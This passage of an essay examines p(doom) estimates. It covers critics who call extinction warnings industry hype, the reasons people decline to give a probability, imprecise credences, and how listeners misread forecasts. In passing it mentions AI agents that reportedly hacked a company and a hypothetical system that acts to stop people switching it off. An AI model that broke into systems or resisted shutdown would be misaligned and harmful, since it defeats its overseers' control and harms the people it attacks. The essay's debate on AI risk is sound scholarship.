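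The description fits some people who give a p(doom) much better than others. Hubinger does think superintelligence could arrive soon. But he does not need to believe it is inevitable, since a 10% chance of extinction within ten years leaves a 90% chance of other outcomes, including one in which nobody builds a superintelligence in that time. Coxon and his allies want the United States and China to agree on a coordinated slowdown if AI becomes too powerful, which would be pointless if they thought nothing could stop it. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave their 2025 book a conditional title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Belief in inevitability matters much more to the companies' reason for carrying on, which Seymour summarises as the fear that worse people will build the technology if conscientious ones don't.

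Hanna also told KQED that many doomers and boosters are the same people. Her example was *AI 2027*'s lead author, Kokotajlo, who she said works at OpenAI, but he had already resigned. The mistake matters because a current employee would have had a much clearer interest in making OpenAI's products look powerful.

Sharing a belief with boosters isn't wrong if the belief is true. During the Cold War, campaigners against nuclear weapons and generals who wanted more of them agreed that one bomb could destroy a city, but the campaigners weren't promoting bombs by saying so. The argument therefore depends on Bender's further claim that AI doesn't do what its sellers promise. She describes language models as systems that put together pieces of words in likely orders without understanding what they mean.

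That claim has become a weaker reason for dismissing the danger. AI has reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad, and Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS News Hour that hundreds of AI agents had worked together to hack the company Hugging Face a few months earlier. Someone can accept that the agents broke in while denying that they understood anything. In the 2025 episode Hanna doubted the enormous computing projects in *AI 2027*, partly because Microsoft and others seemed to be cutting back on data centres, but the industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars since the warnings of 2023. Critics therefore can't simply assume that claims about AI's power are inflated, although this evidence doesn't show that superintelligence is coming within a decade.

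Bender and Hanna have also applied the argument to people with nothing to sell. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)* (2026), they discussed a panel on existential risk that Senator Sanders had hosted. Sanders has proposed banning superintelligence, so if he is promoting the technology, he doesn't intend to.

### Gebru's coded message

Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist who founded the institute where Hanna works, is more concerned with who would control the technology. Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, asked her how AI had come to dominate the news. She said the warnings carried a "coded message" that the machine god will bring utopia if the good guys control it and an apocalypse if people let anyone else control it. She had heard versions of this for more than a decade. In 2015 she asked Elon Musk whether climate change wasn't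 the real existential risk, and he replied that climate change wouldn't kill every single human but AI could.

Gebru connected the latest warnings to the share offerings that OpenAI and Anthropic were planning and to the defence contracts they wanted. On 1 October she had also connected the warnings to regulation. Two days earlier, President Trump and executives including Musk and Amodei had signed voluntary safety standards at the White House, as Goodman (2026) reported in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*. In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru said that the industry's leaders were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as all-knowing and lobbying to police themselves so that nobody could hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain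 it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on AI, also accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture and of using warnings of doom to raise money.

Gebru's account fits Musk well. He signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in developing the most powerful AI systems, while he was investing in an AI company of his own. It doesn't fit Coxon. Ramkumar, who had interviewed him, said Coxon had moved to Anthropic for its reputation for safety and decided within months that no company could develop such systems safely. Coxon therefore wasn't asking the public to trust the good guys.

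Warnings about extinction don't always lead to weak regulation either. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who share many of Gebru's worries, describe a Californian bill that the Center for AI Safety helped to draft. The bill, which the governor rejected in 2024, proposed mandatory safety tests, an oversight board and more legal liability for large technology companies. That added liability is the opposite of what Gebru says the companies' warnings are for.

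Gebru also told Duran that the companies were now using the warnings as an excuse not to go public. Anthropic went public two weeks after the interview appeared. She may have been thinking of OpenAI, but if extinction warnings can be used to explain both why a company goes public and why it doesn't, neither decision is much evidence of why anyone gave the warnings.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the industry has influenced its critics and the press as much as its investors. He thinks technology companies have exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and a political culture that is bad at questioning technologists. When Hinton told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was not unreasonable, the presenter could only say "Wow. Oh my god." Ball doesn't think the companies are cynical, and writes that they have promoted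 the story so successfully that they now seem to believe it. For him the real objection to their claims concerns "the framing" and has little to do with the probabilities.

### Truth, truthfulness and rightness

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas offers a way to separate these complaints. He held that a person who speaks to reach an understanding with others makes three claims, any of which a listener can challenge: truth (things are as the speaker says), truthfulness (the speaker means it) and rightness (saying it is appropriate under the norms that speaker and listener share). If a manager tells an employee, "You need to stay late to finish the accounts," the employee might reply that the accounts are already finished, that the manager really wants someone to lock up, or that the manager has no right to decide how the employee spends the evening. Habermas contrasted this kind of speech with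 strategic action, in which people try to get results through hidden agendas, bargaining or authority.

AI ethics researchers who have applied this scheme conclude that the extinction argument fails on all three counts. On truth, they argue that intelligence belongs to living people who share a language and a way of life, and that expecting it to emerge from computation is a conceptual mistake. On truthfulness, they point to people who would profit from AI. In 2023, for example, OpenAI lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act while its chief executive, Sam Altman, was publicly calling for regulation. On rightness, they object that the argument relies on longtermism, which many people reject, and that poorer countries bear many of the burdens of AI, such as the low-paid work that Kenyans did to label data for ChatGPT.

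The objection about truth is weaker than it looks, because a machine wouldn't need intelligence in this rich sense to be dangerous. Being very good at planning, persuading people and breaking into computers would be enough. Seymour makes a related objection in Jacobin, that people who warn about AI start by describing a system's regular behaviour as a "goal" and then treat the goal as a real cause. But a system that regularly acted to stop people switching it off would be hard to switch off, whether or not it had a goal in any deeper sense.

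The objection about truthfulness has a different problem. Only a person can be sincere or insincere, on a particular occasion, and two people can make the same argument, one honestly and one not. OpenAI's lobbying is a reason to doubt Altman but not Hubinger, who works for a competitor. The critics concede that some people who warn of extinction believe it, and that outsiders can't see anyone's motives, so they can't conclude that the extinction argument as a whole lacks truthfulness.

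As for rightness, the argument doesn't need longtermism, since the deaths of eight billion living people would be bad enough. But listeners have other reasons to challenge rightness. Applied to Hubinger's claim, the three challenges look like this:

| | What Hubinger could say | What an AI ethics researcher could reply |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | The prospect of AI that improves itself justifies a credence above 10%. | Nobody has shown good grounds for that figure. |
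| Truthfulness | He earnestly believes it. | Very little, unless there is evidence that he doesn't. |
| Rightness | The public is entitled to know what insiders fear. | People who fear this should stop building it, and the industry shouldn't choose which dangers the public discusses. |

The words "earnestly believe" are a claim to truthfulness, which many of Coxon's and Hubinger's critics accept while challenging something else. Seymour says he doesn't doubt that both men speak in good faith. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejects Coxon's claim about extinction but thinks Coxon is presumably well placed to say what people at OpenAI and Anthropic commonly think. Ball's complaint about framing challenges rightness, as does Bender's complaint, which Ball quotes, about how the news was constructing expertise. A safety researcher who answers these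 critics by insisting that the fear is real is defending a claim they didn't attack.

### Whether danger sells

Serazio's argument assumes that a number promotes a product if it makes the product look powerful. This is false of most products, since no airline would attract passengers by announcing that 10% of its flights might crash. AI is different because the danger would come from its abilities, whereas a plane that crashes has failed to do what its makers promised. A system that outwitted humanity would have exceeded most of its makers' promises. Serazio jokes that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle your work emails.

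Selfish investors could also take the 10% literally and still buy shares in an AI company. If AI kills everyone, their other shares will be worthless too, whereas if a company's medicine kills its customers, only that company's shares collapse. In the other 90% of cases, they might own part of the most valuable company in history. They have more reason to fear what the warning might lead governments to do, such as banning superintelligence or forcing the industry to slow down. Hubinger's post may have pushed the price of Anthropic's shares up by making AI look more powerful, and down by making regulation more likely.

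Blix and Glimmer point out that when a company says its AI will replace workers, investors and employers hear a sales pitch, but workers hear a threat. A warning of extinction divides its audience in a similar way. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials encourage people to let AI organise their book clubs or write their children's fan letters. If companies thought the fear of extinction would win over households, they would presumably use it in their commercials instead.

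The effect of these warnings on public institutions is also uncertain. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argues that overstating AI's capabilities has encouraged its use in war and health care, and makes people who don't know the technology more likely to accept its mistakes. That is a serious harm of hype. But the warnings might have the opposite effect to boasting, because a general who believed that AI might escape human control would have a reason to keep it away from weapons.

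The evidence for attention, which Hubinger's post plainly attracted, is much better than the evidence for money. There is also good evidence of influence on policy. Bareis and colleagues report that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. A year later, Yoshua Bengio was chairing one of the working groups on the Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

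Bareis and colleagues also suggest how numbers contribute to this influence. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that calculations of probabilities, thresholds and dates were very common. They argue that such numbers sound authoritative and also create pressure to act, because saying that a measure would reduce the risk by a given percentage implies that somebody ought to take it. This is plausible, but the review covers what researchers wrote and doesn't test how readers responded.

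The claim that extinction talk raises money rests mostly on timing. Bareis and colleagues say that companies promote the idea of human-level AI to increase their value, and Serazio observes that hundreds of billions of dollars in investment followed the open letter of 2023. But AI systems also improved greatly in those years, and investors would have noticed that without any warnings. To show that the warnings helped, someone would have to compare investors' reactions with and without them, for example by giving two similar groups the same description of a company and including a p(doom) for only one.

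### Whether a benefit shows a motive

Even if Hubinger's number brought Anthropic money, this wouldn't show that he gave it for that reason. A doctor who recommends an operation may earn a fee from it and still believe the patient needs it. The fee is a reason to get a second opinion, but it doesn't show that the doctor was dishonest.

Coxon's denial is weak evidence by itself, since someone taking part in a stunt would deny it too. His claim that executives sound more worried in private is more informative, because a marketing campaign would normally involve more alarm in public than in private, but outsiders have only his word for it. His resignation is better evidence, because giving up a job at a leading AI company would be a large sacrifice to make just to advertise it. Ramkumar argued that Coxon had left the industry and so didn't necessarily have anything to gain. That may be slightly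 too generous, since former employees sometimes keep shares and a famous resignation can start a new career. Hinton also left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely about the dangers of AI.

This argument doesn't help Hubinger, because he kept his job. But weeks before the share offering he admitted that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and that does help him, because no advertiser would want to say it.

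The warnings are also older than the products. Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and Musk compared AI to "summoning a demon" in the same year. OpenAI dates from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021. Seymour writes that fear of AI was part of the justification for founding OpenAI. So nobody invented the fear for the 2026 share offerings, but it may have helped to raise money from the beginning, because OpenAI's founders were asking people to pay for a safer rival to Google's DeepMind. Gebru draws on much the same history to argue that the billionaires who fund AI have always talked like this.

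These facts can be explained without anyone lying. A hospital that earns money from every operation will tend, over the years, to hire and promote surgeons who believe in operating, and it may end up recommending too many operations even if every surgeon is honest. AI companies could work in the same way. People who think superintelligence is close and dangerous have a strong reason to join a company that promises to build it safely, and the company has a reason to value them. Ramkumar noted that many of the people most worried about AI work at Anthropic. This version of the hype argument explains why warnings come so often from inside the industry, and evidence that the warnings are sincere doesn't count against it. However, it doesn't show that the warnings are false, because people who worry about a real danger are also more likely to take jobs dealing with it.

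The critics' choice of words often suggests a stronger charge, that someone is deliberately deceiving the public. Bender and Hanna called their book *The AI Con*, Duran introduced his interview by asking whether the apocalyptic story was "a massive marketing scheme", and Seymour's article has "Aggressive Sales Pitch" in its title. Safety researchers who hear these words understandably think they are being called liars and reply with evidence that they are sincere. Some critics do mean to accuse them. Marcus describes people who spread falsehoods about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and called him a Democratic operative without real evidence.

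Critics who mean only that warnings have a promotional effect should say so, and say which part of the warning they think is inflated. Safety researchers could do more to prevent the effect. For example, when they quote Hubinger's number, they could include his qualification about today's models, because with it his warning does little to promote anything Anthropic was selling at the time.

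## Hearing a refusal to give a number as evasion

Hubinger volunteered his number. On 6 December 2023, Chuck Schumer, then US Senate majority leader, opened a private forum on AI and doomsday scenarios by asking all seventeen participants for their p(doom) and "p(hope)" for artificial general intelligence. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, reported that each had thirty seconds or less to answer.

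Bender and Hanna report in *The AI Con* that the p(doom) figures ran from 0 to 90%. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation that Yudkowsky co-founded, put his somewhere in the double digits and saw little use in being more exact. Hodan Omaar, a policy analyst at a technology think tank, gave no figure but said hers was about the same as for other dangers that nobody has shown to be real, such as physicists making a black hole in a particle accelerator. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, rejected the question, telling Miller that doom was "not a probability, it's a decision problem". Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023) reports that some people declined to answer and that Schumer wouldn't give Axios his own p(doom) either.

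Safety researchers often take a refusal like Russell's as a sign that someone isn't worried or hasn't thought about the risk. That would be wrong about Russell, who was one of the main signatories of the open letter that called for a pause in AI development earlier that year. But safety researchers have a serious argument for being suspicious of refusals in general.

### Why refusing looks like evasion

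In 2006, Yudkowsky argued that people who say "I don't know" still act on a guess. He was discussing how many apples were on a tree that neither he nor the other person had seen, and he guessed between 10 and 1,000. He said he would also bet a dollar to win a million that there were fewer than twenty, which meant he gave that outcome a real probability whether he admitted it or not. Similarly, people who say they don't know whether cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) works must still either sign up or not, and most will not. Yudkowsky thought "I don't know" was usually a cover for doing what people were going to do anyway, without examining their guess or even noticing they had made one.

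Applied to AI, the argument is mainly about accountability. An official who lets a company train a larger model is treating the danger as small enough to accept, even if the official says nobody can know the probability. If the official says "2%", other people can compare that figure with the evidence, with other estimates and with how the official treats a 2% danger elsewhere. Without a figure, the decision still goes ahead, but other people can't check the judgment behind it in this way.

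Alexander named one version of this mistake in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (Astral Codex Ten): saying that a situation is completely uncertain and concluding that it will be fine. He was criticizing the economist Tyler Cowen, whose *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (Marginal Revolution, 2023) argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody foresaw those of the printing press. Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism", called existential risk from AI a "distant possibility", and urged readers to "take the plunge".

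Alexander asks what people would do if astronomers spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. Nobody has a base rate for alien starships, but nobody would conclude that this one was safe. Listing ninety-nine harmless reasons for the visit and one harmful one wouldn't make the chance of disaster 1%, because there is no reason to treat the hundred possibilities as equally likely. (His own claim in the same post that total ignorance means 50% has a similar weakness.) He then asks whether "distant possibility" means 33%, his own estimate at the time, or 1%. He suspects that Cowen had no figure in mind and liked the phrase because it sounds open-minded while discouraging worry.

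This is a little unfair to Cowen, who didn't infer that AI was safe from its unpredictability. He argued that a long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending whatever anybody did, and that AI would at least bring large benefits, including help with other existential risks. His answer to whether he would board a plane with no idea if it could land is roughly that everyone is already in the air. But going ahead with AI is only a good idea if it isn't much more likely than the alternatives to kill everyone. Cowen's case therefore needs a judgement about the odds, which he gives in words, and Alexander is entitled to ask what probability he means by "distant".

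Liron Shapira, who debated Masrani and Chugg, took a similar line against Narayanan and Kapoor. In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), he went through an interview with Kapoor point by point and attributed the essay's conclusions to a "simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology", the view that beliefs come in degrees that follow the laws of probability and change with the evidence. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the essay, because Narayanan and Kapoor accept that one-off events can have probabilities and object only to governments relying on P(doom) estimates.

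Shapira has a better argument for asking the question. He says the debate on his show between the physicist Max Tegmark and the policy analyst Dean Ball became much clearer once Tegmark put his p(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. The difference seemed to explain most of their disagreement about policy. If that is typical, a guest who refuses to answer is withholding the most useful thing they could tell the audience.

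Safety researchers can also point out that critics who refuse to give a number often have opinions about the risk anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor give no p(doom), yet they write in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that restricting AI development is likely to increase the probability of extinction. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%, they said this was about a thousand times too high for the label. That puts their limit for calling someone a techno-optimist near 0.015%. The limit doesn't give their own credence, but people who can sort probabilities this way evidently don't find the question meaningless.

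### Five things a refusal can mean

Someone who calls a refusal to give a number evasive assumes that the other person has a number and is hiding it. That is sometimes true, but the person may also have no precise credence, or have one they consider unsuitable to share publicly. They may find the question too poorly defined to answer, or think that answering would mean accepting someone else's choice of subject.

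Jason Wolfe, the OpenAI employee who didn't know his own probabilities, seems to have had no precise credence. He was openly alarmed, so he wasn't avoiding the subject.

Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI systems to make them safer, has a number but prefers not to share it. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* quotes him telling an interviewer, "I am not particularly confident in my answer". He added that asking people for off-the-cuff numbers makes the numbers seem to matter more than they do. A modest person who has seen how widely the estimates differ might also hesitate to give one. The Cosmos Institute asks readers to imagine a roomful of cardiologists with the same scans and the same training who put one patient's chance of heart failure anywhere between 0.1% and 99%.

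Yudkowsky conceded in 2006 that a speaker is responsible for what the listener will understand, and that "I don't know" can be the least misleading answer to someone who would mistake a guess for knowledge. He objected to people who also say it to themselves. He now dislikes p(doom) altogether, though he is among the most pessimistic people in the field. He thinks that most people lack the training in calibration to give a meaningful figure, that forcing his own intuitions into that form may distort them, and that people swap their numbers like astrological signs.

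Others decline because the question is ill-formed. People use *doom* to mean different things. The podcaster Lex Fridman apparently uses p(doom) for the chance that AI ever kills us, according to *Stop talking about p(doom)*, and other people include nuclear war and climate change. The term *AI* is also unclear. Bender and Hanna regard it as a marketing term for several kinds of automation, including systems that help to set bail, sort photographs, recommend films or transcribe speech. Hardly anybody thinks a transcription system will end humanity, so anyone asking the question needs to specify which technology they mean.

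Russell complained that the probability depends on what people decide to do. Yudkowsky makes the same point when he says that any estimate should be conditional on an action. People often estimate the chances of things they partly control. I can say that I'll probably be on time for work tomorrow, even though it depends on when I leave the house. But the senators could change the policy, and people who can do that need to know the chance under each option. Schumer (2023), *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, set aside the first hour of the forum for risks and the second for solutions, so the participants gave their odds before anyone had discussed what the government might do.

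Bender and Hanna refuse to give a number because of the agenda they see behind the question. They begin their book with Schumer's forum and call p(doom) "the wrong metric and the wrong framing". They respond by describing people whom automated systems have already harmed. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his two young daughters because a face recognition search had matched his driving licence to footage of somebody else's theft. Three years later, they arrested Porcha Woodruff after another false match. She was eight months pregnant and began to have contractions during the eleven hours they held her. Bender and Hanna think that p(doom) lets powerful people imagine themselves saving humanity while ignoring cases like these.

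A person could think that p(doom) was the wrong question for the Senate and also have a high p(doom). Similarly, a tenant at a meeting about a boiler leaking carbon monoxide might refuse to estimate the probability of an earthquake because they object to the change of subject, even if they are very worried about earthquakes. One participant, Okezue Bell, argued that AI's current harms and the risk of catastrophe should be discussed together, because discrimination and disinformation could grow into much larger dangers if nobody deals with them now.

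Bender and Hanna, though, give an opinion about the danger along with their objection. They write that p(doom) estimates come from fantasy, not data, and the cover of their book gives "no" as the answer to "Is AI going to take over the world?" A safety researcher may think the answer is wrong and ask how Bender and Hanna can be so sure, but they haven't dodged the question.

That leaves actual evasion, where someone has a view and conceals it because it would embarrass them or oblige them to do something. If Coxon is right that executives who sound calm in the press express fear in private, some of them are evading. People can also evade by giving a number. Russell told Miller that several people at the forum gave a p(doom) of zero, and that they were almost exactly the people with a financial interest in AI. Zero is a convenient answer for anyone who wants to avoid further questions. Outsiders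 can't check Russell's account, because the meeting was private, and people who stand to profit from a technology may sincerely think it safe. Still, his account is a reason not to assume that people who give a number are more candid than people who don't.

Some silences mean nothing at all, as when Margaret Mitchell ignored the email inviting her to take part in Grace's survey.

### Declining both sides of a bet

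Philosophers and statisticians have developed a theory from the claim that some people have no precise credence, though the claim may sound like an excuse. The theory is easiest to understand with a bet on a disaster that people would survive.

Suppose someone offers Nadia a ticket that pays £100 if an AI accident kills at least a thousand people before 2036. She would buy it for £2 or less, sell one for £20 or more, and do neither at any price in between. On the betting definition, her credence is the price at which she is equally willing to buy and to sell, divided by £100, but she has no such price. The statistician Peter Walley built a theory around pairs of buying and selling prices like hers in *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* (1991). The most she would pay gives her lower probability, 2%, and the least she would accept gives her upper probability, 20%.

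An imprecise credence is a state of belief that only a range or set of probabilities can describe. The philosopher Isaac Levi, who defended the idea in the 1970s, distinguished it from a precise credence that is hard to measure. Someone who can't tell whether their own credence is 9% or 11% has a precise credence but can't identify it by introspection. Nadia may know her own mind well, but she thinks the evidence doesn't favour any one figure between 2% and 20%, so she doesn't adopt one.

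James Joyce, another philosopher, compares such a person to a committee. Each member has an exact credence, and the person holds only the opinions that all the members share. The members of Nadia's committee all think the accident is less likely than a coin landing heads and more likely than drawing the ace of spades from a full pack. They disagree about whether it is more likely than rolling a six, so Nadia has no opinion on that.

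A defender of precise credences could reply that Carla, who put the chance of an accident at exactly 10% with almost no evidence, was both precise and open-minded, because she would change her number as soon as she learned something. But Carla had to start with an exact distribution over all the possible accident rates, and Joyce would ask what in her scant evidence justified that distribution rather than a slightly different one. Narayanan and Kapoor seem to agree with Joyce. In a note to their essay, they write that a forecaster's true belief about extinction tends to be a wide range, and they doubt that people ordinarily mean the average of that range when they speak of a belief.

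### Elga's argument for precise credences

In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010), the philosopher Adam Elga argued that imprecise credences permit people to pass up guaranteed money. His example involves a stranger who pulls toothpaste and a live jellyfish out of a bag, but the argument works just as well with Nadia's ticket.

She learns that she will receive two offers, one straight after the other. She can buy a ticket for £8, and then she can sell an identical ticket for £12. If she does both, the tickets cancel out and she makes £4 whatever happens to AI. For someone with a precise credence *p*, the expected gains are

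buying: 100*p* − 8  selling: 12 − 100*p*

These add up to 4, so at least one is positive whatever *p* is, and nobody with a precise credence who cares only about expected winnings would refuse both offers, but Nadia might. Across her range, the expected gain from buying runs from a loss of £6 to a gain of £12, and from selling it runs from a gain of £10 to a loss of £8. If she may turn down any bet that some of her committee oppose, she may turn down both, which would leave her with nothing when she could have had £4 for certain. Elga concluded that rational people have precise credences.

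The natural reply is that Nadia should plan to take both offers and stick to the plan, since her whole committee prefers taking both to taking neither. Elga answers that once she has turned down the first offer, she faces exactly the choice she would have faced if nobody had made it. If someone who receives only the second offer may refuse it, it is hard to see why Nadia may not. Defenders of imprecise credences have several responses, and the dispute is still open. Some think that sticking to a sensible plan is part of being rational, even when each step looks optional by itself. Moss, in *Credal Dilemmas* (2015), argued that our intuitions about rational action over time are more complicated than Elga's argument allows, partly because it can be reasonable to change one's mind between choices.

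The mistake Elga describes can occur in government without anyone offering such bets. Suppose two laboratories each face the same chance of a £100 million accident. An official refuses to spend £8 million on preventing it at the first, because the chance may be as low as 2%, but keeps spending £12 million on preventing it at the second, because the chance may be as high as 20%. Protecting the first laboratory instead of the second would be just as effective and save £4 million.

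The official has used the same uncertainty to justify doing nothing in one case and spending more in another. Safety researchers are right to object to that, and stating a probability is one way to prevent it. The official could also notice the inconsistency by comparing the two decisions, without choosing a number. Even if Elga is right that everyone ought to have precise credences, it doesn't follow that everyone has them. A person who says "I have no exact figure" may fall short of ideal rationality, but they aren't hiding anything.

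### What a choice reveals

Yudkowsky is right that people who refuse to give odds still have to act, but their actions reveal less about their probabilities than his argument requires. Even his own bet on the apple tree, a dollar against a million, shows only that he thought the chance of fewer than twenty apples was better than about one in a million.

Suppose a government could require a precaution that costs £1 billion and would certainly prevent an AI accident that would do £100 billion of damage. If it cares only about expected costs, the precaution is worth buying when the chance of the accident is above 1%. A minister who rejects it has therefore shown a credence below 1%, which might be 0.9% or one in a billion, while a minister who accepts it might have a credence of 2% or 95%. If the minister's credence is imprecise, running from 0.2% to 5%, either choice is defensible, and rejecting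 the precaution shows only that part of the range is below 1%. Further decisions with different costs would reveal more about the minister's credence, but even a long series of them wouldn't reduce an imprecise credence to a single figure.

The minister may also value the damage differently. Someone who thinks the accident would do only £20 billion of damage should reject the precaution unless the chance of the accident is above 5%. An observer who knows only that the minister rejected the precaution can't tell whether the minister thinks the accident is unlikely or thinks it would do less damage.

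A third possibility is that the choice reflects a standard of proof. A juror who thinks a defendant is 80% likely to be guilty should still vote to acquit, and that vote doesn't imply a belief that the defendant is innocent. Narayanan and Kapoor's opposition to restrictions can be understood in a similar way. They want governments to choose policies that would do more good than harm even if the risk from AI were negligible, and they put the burden of proof on people who want to limit others' freedom. Somebody could hold that view with a p(doom) of 5%. A safety researcher may well think this is the wrong standard when everyone's life is at stake, but asking for Narayanan and Kapoor's p(doom) wouldn't settle that disagreement about who must prove what.

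Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would increase the risk is different because it is about the risk itself. It still doesn't commit them to a number. A person can know that taking the batteries out of a smoke alarm makes a house more dangerous without knowing how likely a fire is. But that person can also explain how smoke alarms save lives, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor left their explanation for a later essay. Until they gave it, readers had good reason to press them on why the risk would go up.

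Bourgon said at the forum that the chance was unacceptably high whether it was a coin flip (50%), two heads in a row (25%) or Russian roulette (about 17%), and he would want the same policy at all three. Someone who would make the same decision anywhere in their range has no practical need to pick a number from it. The same is true of a sceptic who puts the chance somewhere between one in a million and one in a billion. Refusing to be more exact is a problem only for people whose range includes the point at which they would change their minds.

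### Questions that tell refusals apart

When someone declines to give a p(doom), one more question will often show why.

| Reason for refusing | A useful next question | A likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| No precise credence | What is the lowest figure you could defend, and the highest? | "Between 2% and 20%." |
| A credence unfit for the public | Is it more or less likely than a nuclear war? What would change your mind? | A comparison and some reasons, but still no figure to quote |
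| An ill-formed question | What is the chance that AI kills everyone by 2036 if governments pass no new laws? | A figure or a range, now that the question is clear |
| Someone else's agenda | What should we be discussing, and would anything make you add this danger to the list? | Present harms, and perhaps some evidence that would matter |
| Evasion | Any of the above | Another reason not to answer |

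Asking for a range is the easiest of these. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* argues that most people should answer this way. The format allows one unhelpful answer, "anywhere from 0 to 100%". On Joyce's picture, if someone meant that, the committee representing their beliefs would include every possible opinion. No evidence could change their range, since some members would always remain at each extreme. They would also have no basis for calling restrictions on AI either unnecessary or urgent. Most people who claim to be this uncertain turn out to have firmer opinions as soon as the conversation moves to policy.

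A comparison can be almost as informative as a number. Omaar compared AI to black holes from particle accelerators, a danger that physicists have studied and dismissed, which showed that she thought the chance was tiny. She also gave a reason that others could dispute by asking whether the two cases are alike.

Conditional estimates best answer Russell's objection, and they also expose differences that a single p(doom) hides. Suppose one person is certain that somebody will build superintelligence within ten years and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will kill everyone. Another thinks there is only a 10% chance that anyone will build it, but is certain that it would kill everyone. Both will say "10%" if Schumer asks for their p(doom). The first may oppose a ban because it would give up a 90% chance of enormous benefits, while the second has no reason to oppose one. Yudkowsky makes this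 point when he warns that people with the same number can have wildly different pictures of what is going on. He would rather ask people for the least demanding policy that they think would prevent extinction. Commenters pointed out that this question doesn't specify whose policy it means or how small the remaining risk must be before a policy counts as preventing extinction. One of them suggested asking people what would change their p(doom), which they can answer without giving a figure.

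It is fair to call someone evasive if they still refuse to give a number after the other person has fixed the problems with the question, and they are doing or recommending something that depends on the answer. An ethics researcher who studies face recognition and has no opinion on superintelligence can just say "I don't know", because nothing in that work depends on it. A chief executive who is building the technology needs to say more, and so does a critic who says that the danger is too uncertain to estimate and also too small to justify a new law.

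Schumer's refusal is harder to judge. He was helping to decide what Congress would do about AI, so the public had some right to know how dangerous he thought it was. But a percentage from the leader of the Senate would have made headlines, and he may have had nothing better than a guess. It would have been fairer to ask him, for example, what he would need to hear before he supported a limit on training more powerful models. If he had refused to answer that too, it would have been reasonable to call him evasive.

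## How listeners interpret probabilities in numbers and in words

Listeners need to know a speaker's credence before they can accept or reject it, but psychologists have found that people often interpret the same probability differently. Most of their experiments used weather forecasts, official statistics or climate reports. Very few concerned AI, so applying the results to p(doom) involves some guesswork.

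### Thirty percent of what

For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what that forecast means. Respondents could answer that it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of the people in Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens did. The most common answer in those four cities was that it would rain for 30% of the time.

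People who take a 30% chance of rain to mean that it will rain in 30% of the area, or for 30% of the day, treat possible rain as certain. Some people in New York and Berlin thought it meant that three out of ten meteorologists believed it would rain. Gigerenzer and his colleagues blame the forecast, because it doesn't specify a reference class (what the 30% is a percentage of) and people have to supply their own. They give the example of a psychiatrist who told patients that they had a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem if they took Prozac. Many thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters, but he meant that three to five of every ten patients had such problems.

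The psychiatrist solved this by talking about ten patients, but a person giving a p(doom) has no similar group to mention. The closest equivalent in the survey came from a young woman in Athens, who said, "If we had 100 lives, it would rain in 30 of these tomorrow." Just as some people think a 30% chance of rain means that 30% of meteorologists expect rain, someone who hears that "AI researchers put the risk at 5%" could easily conclude that 5% of researchers expect a disaster and the other 95% don't. The median respondent to Grace's survey gave a 5% chance, and most respondents gave at least that.

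Familiarity with such forecasts helped only a little. Although Dutch forecasts had included probabilities since 1975, the Dutch weather institute still confused the forecaster's certainty with the number of places where it would rain on its website. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist who put similar questions to 450 American college students, thinks only about half the population understands a 20% chance of rain, according to Begley, a science journalist. So readers are unlikely to understand p(doom) figures better just because newspapers print more of them.

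The reference class also matters in a comparison Axios made in September 2026. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety telling them before take-off that there was a one-in-ten chance that the next generation of aircraft would end in catastrophe, and that Boeing didn't know how to make it safe. Most passengers would probably take this to mean that one plane in ten would crash, which would make huge numbers of deaths certain. Hubinger was talking about a single event that would happen to everybody or not at all. A figure for planes would also normally come from crash records, whereas Axios says a laboratory's 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty.

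But calling it shorthand doesn't reduce the danger. Researchers who really have a credence of 0.1 should be as reluctant to go ahead as the passenger would be to fly, however little evidence they have. If they only mean that they don't know, they shouldn't say 10%, because outsiders can't tell that from the number.

### When 50 means "no idea"

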